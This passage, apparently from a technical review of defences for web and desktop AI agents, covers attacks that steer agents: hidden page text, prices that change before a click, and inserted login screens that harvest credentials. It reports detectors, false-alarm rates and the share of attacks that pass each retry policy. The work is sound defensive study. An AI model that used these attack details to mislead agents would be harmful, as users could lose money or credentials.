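| Visible (new overlays and raised windows) | 180 of 180 |
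| Invisible, in the page's DOM | 1 of 45 |

An unrelated animation in the browser accidentally caused the one stop in the second row. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds.

It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Xu also set the thresholds on an Ubuntu desktop where less than 0.05% of the pixels change each second. A shopping site with a rotating banner would exceed the 0.2% limit almost immediately.

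Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same problem in browsers, where the website itself causes the change. They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. In one case, the user wants a ticket for at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is deciding. All ten agents bought or clicked the wrong thing in at least some cases.

How an agent clicks mattered more than which view it reads. The seven agents that click by coordinates hit the wrong target when a pop-up or a late-loading advertisement moved the page. The three that name an element did not, because the element kept its identity when it moved. All ten failed when a price changed, because they still clicked the intended button even though the reason for clicking it no longer applied.

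Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the DOM and layout while the model decides, and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. They added it to one agent and ran each case ten times. Without the defence, the agent failed at least once in every case, and a warning in its instructions made no difference. The agent never failed with the defence in place. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the click. They suggest that browsers could close it by accepting an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the target, and refusing the action if the condition no longer holds.

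They acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless changes can also trigger the defence, but don't report how often. Monitoring the DOM may catch some changes that Xu's screenshots miss, while screenshots show other programs' windows, which the DOM doesn't include. An agent on a desktop would probably need both.

### Checking how a screen came about

Sometimes a page is consistent across views and doesn't change, but shouldn't have appeared. For example, a login screen is suspicious if it appears after the user taps "View order" rather than "Sign in". The agent would type the password whether it used the tree or the screenshot, so an alarm that compares the two decisions would not go off.

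Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, built a detector for such cases. They trained a small model on 1.8 million real steps, mostly from phones, to predict what follows an action. It predicts a numerical representation $\hat{z}$ of the next screen instead of drawing it. The detector then compares the prediction with the representation $z$ of the screen that actually appears:

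$$\text{surprise} = 1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z)$$

The score is near zero when the new screen matches the prediction and rises as the two diverge.

To test the surprise score, Zhang and colleagues made 222 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair end in exactly the same login screen or other request for credentials, one after an action that led there and the other after an unrelated action, so a detector that looks only at the final screen can do no better than guessing. The surprise score reached an AUC of 0.987 and took 17 milliseconds per step. Gemini 3.7 Flash, given both screens and the action, reached 0.995. Three people who judged 40 of the examples averaged 0.958.

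Harmless changes to a screen, such as a notification or a redesigned menu, can also be surprising. When Zhang and colleagues compared hijacked steps with harmless surprises, the score distinguished them barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.513. They then trained a simple classifier on the direction in which the screen differed from the prediction, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.953. The classifier did somewhat worse than the score on the original task, with an AUC of 0.930, so a builder would want to use both.

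Detecting real hijacking may be harder than this test. Zhang and colleagues made the hijacked examples by inserting a screen from an unrelated session, which may have come from a different app with a different design, but an attacker could imitate the shop's own login page. An AUC of 0.987 also doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at a useful setting. When attacks are rare, the detector is usable only if that number is low.

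### When to use the alarm

False alarms make it impractical to compare decisions at every step. The comparison makes more sense just before an action that is hard to undo, such as placing an order, sending personal data or deleting a file. If harmless disagreements occur at 9% of steps, checking only two steps of a 20-step purchase leaves about 83% of clean purchases without a false alarm, compared with 15% if every step is checked. The agent could still be steered to the wrong shop or product earlier. A check at the end can catch some of this if it requires each run to state the product, price, seller and delivery address from its own view before ordering.

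One view should be text and the other a picture. HTML and the accessibility tree often contain the same hidden text, so comparing those two would miss many of the attacks the alarm is best at detecting.

Both views must also contain the information needed for the decision. A task like Levy and colleagues' chart question would raise a false alarm on every clean run, so builders should exclude such steps or handle them separately.

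The check requires one extra model call at each protected step, and a screenshot usually makes that call less expensive than a full tree does. If both calls run at once, the added delay is only the extra time the slower call takes compared with the usual one. The software should then recheck the page immediately before the click.

### What to do when it fires

The agent should hold the action and capture both views again, in case a banner or a price was still loading. One retry also removes many false alarms caused by chance. If all of the 9% were random variation, requiring two disagreements in a row would reduce it to 0.81%, or about 81 false alarms in 10,000 steps. The retry would not remove disagreements caused by the views themselves.

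Each retry also gives an attack another chance to capture both decisions. If the captures are independent and vary at random from run to run, one retry raises the share of attacks that go through from 8.75% to

$$c + (a + b - 2c)\,c = 0.0875 + 0.425 \times 0.0875 \approx 12.5\%$$

An agent that kept trying until its decisions matched would let through about 15%. The software should therefore allow one retry and then stop.

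Adding a third view and taking a majority vote is risky. Text hidden on the page could lead the agent to choose the attacker's action from both the HTML and the tree, outvoting its decision from the screenshot.

If the decisions still differ, the software can run the OCR comparison on that one page to look for the cause, and then ask the user. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) warns that a user's approval provides no security if an attacker can influence the description of the action. An attacker could influence a summary written by the agent, because the agent has just read the suspicious page. The software should instead fill in a fixed form with the site's address, the control the agent would press and the data it would send, and show both versions of anything that differs. For the lamp, the user would see that the price is €49 in the code and €94 on the screen. If nobody is available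 to answer, the agent should not place the order.
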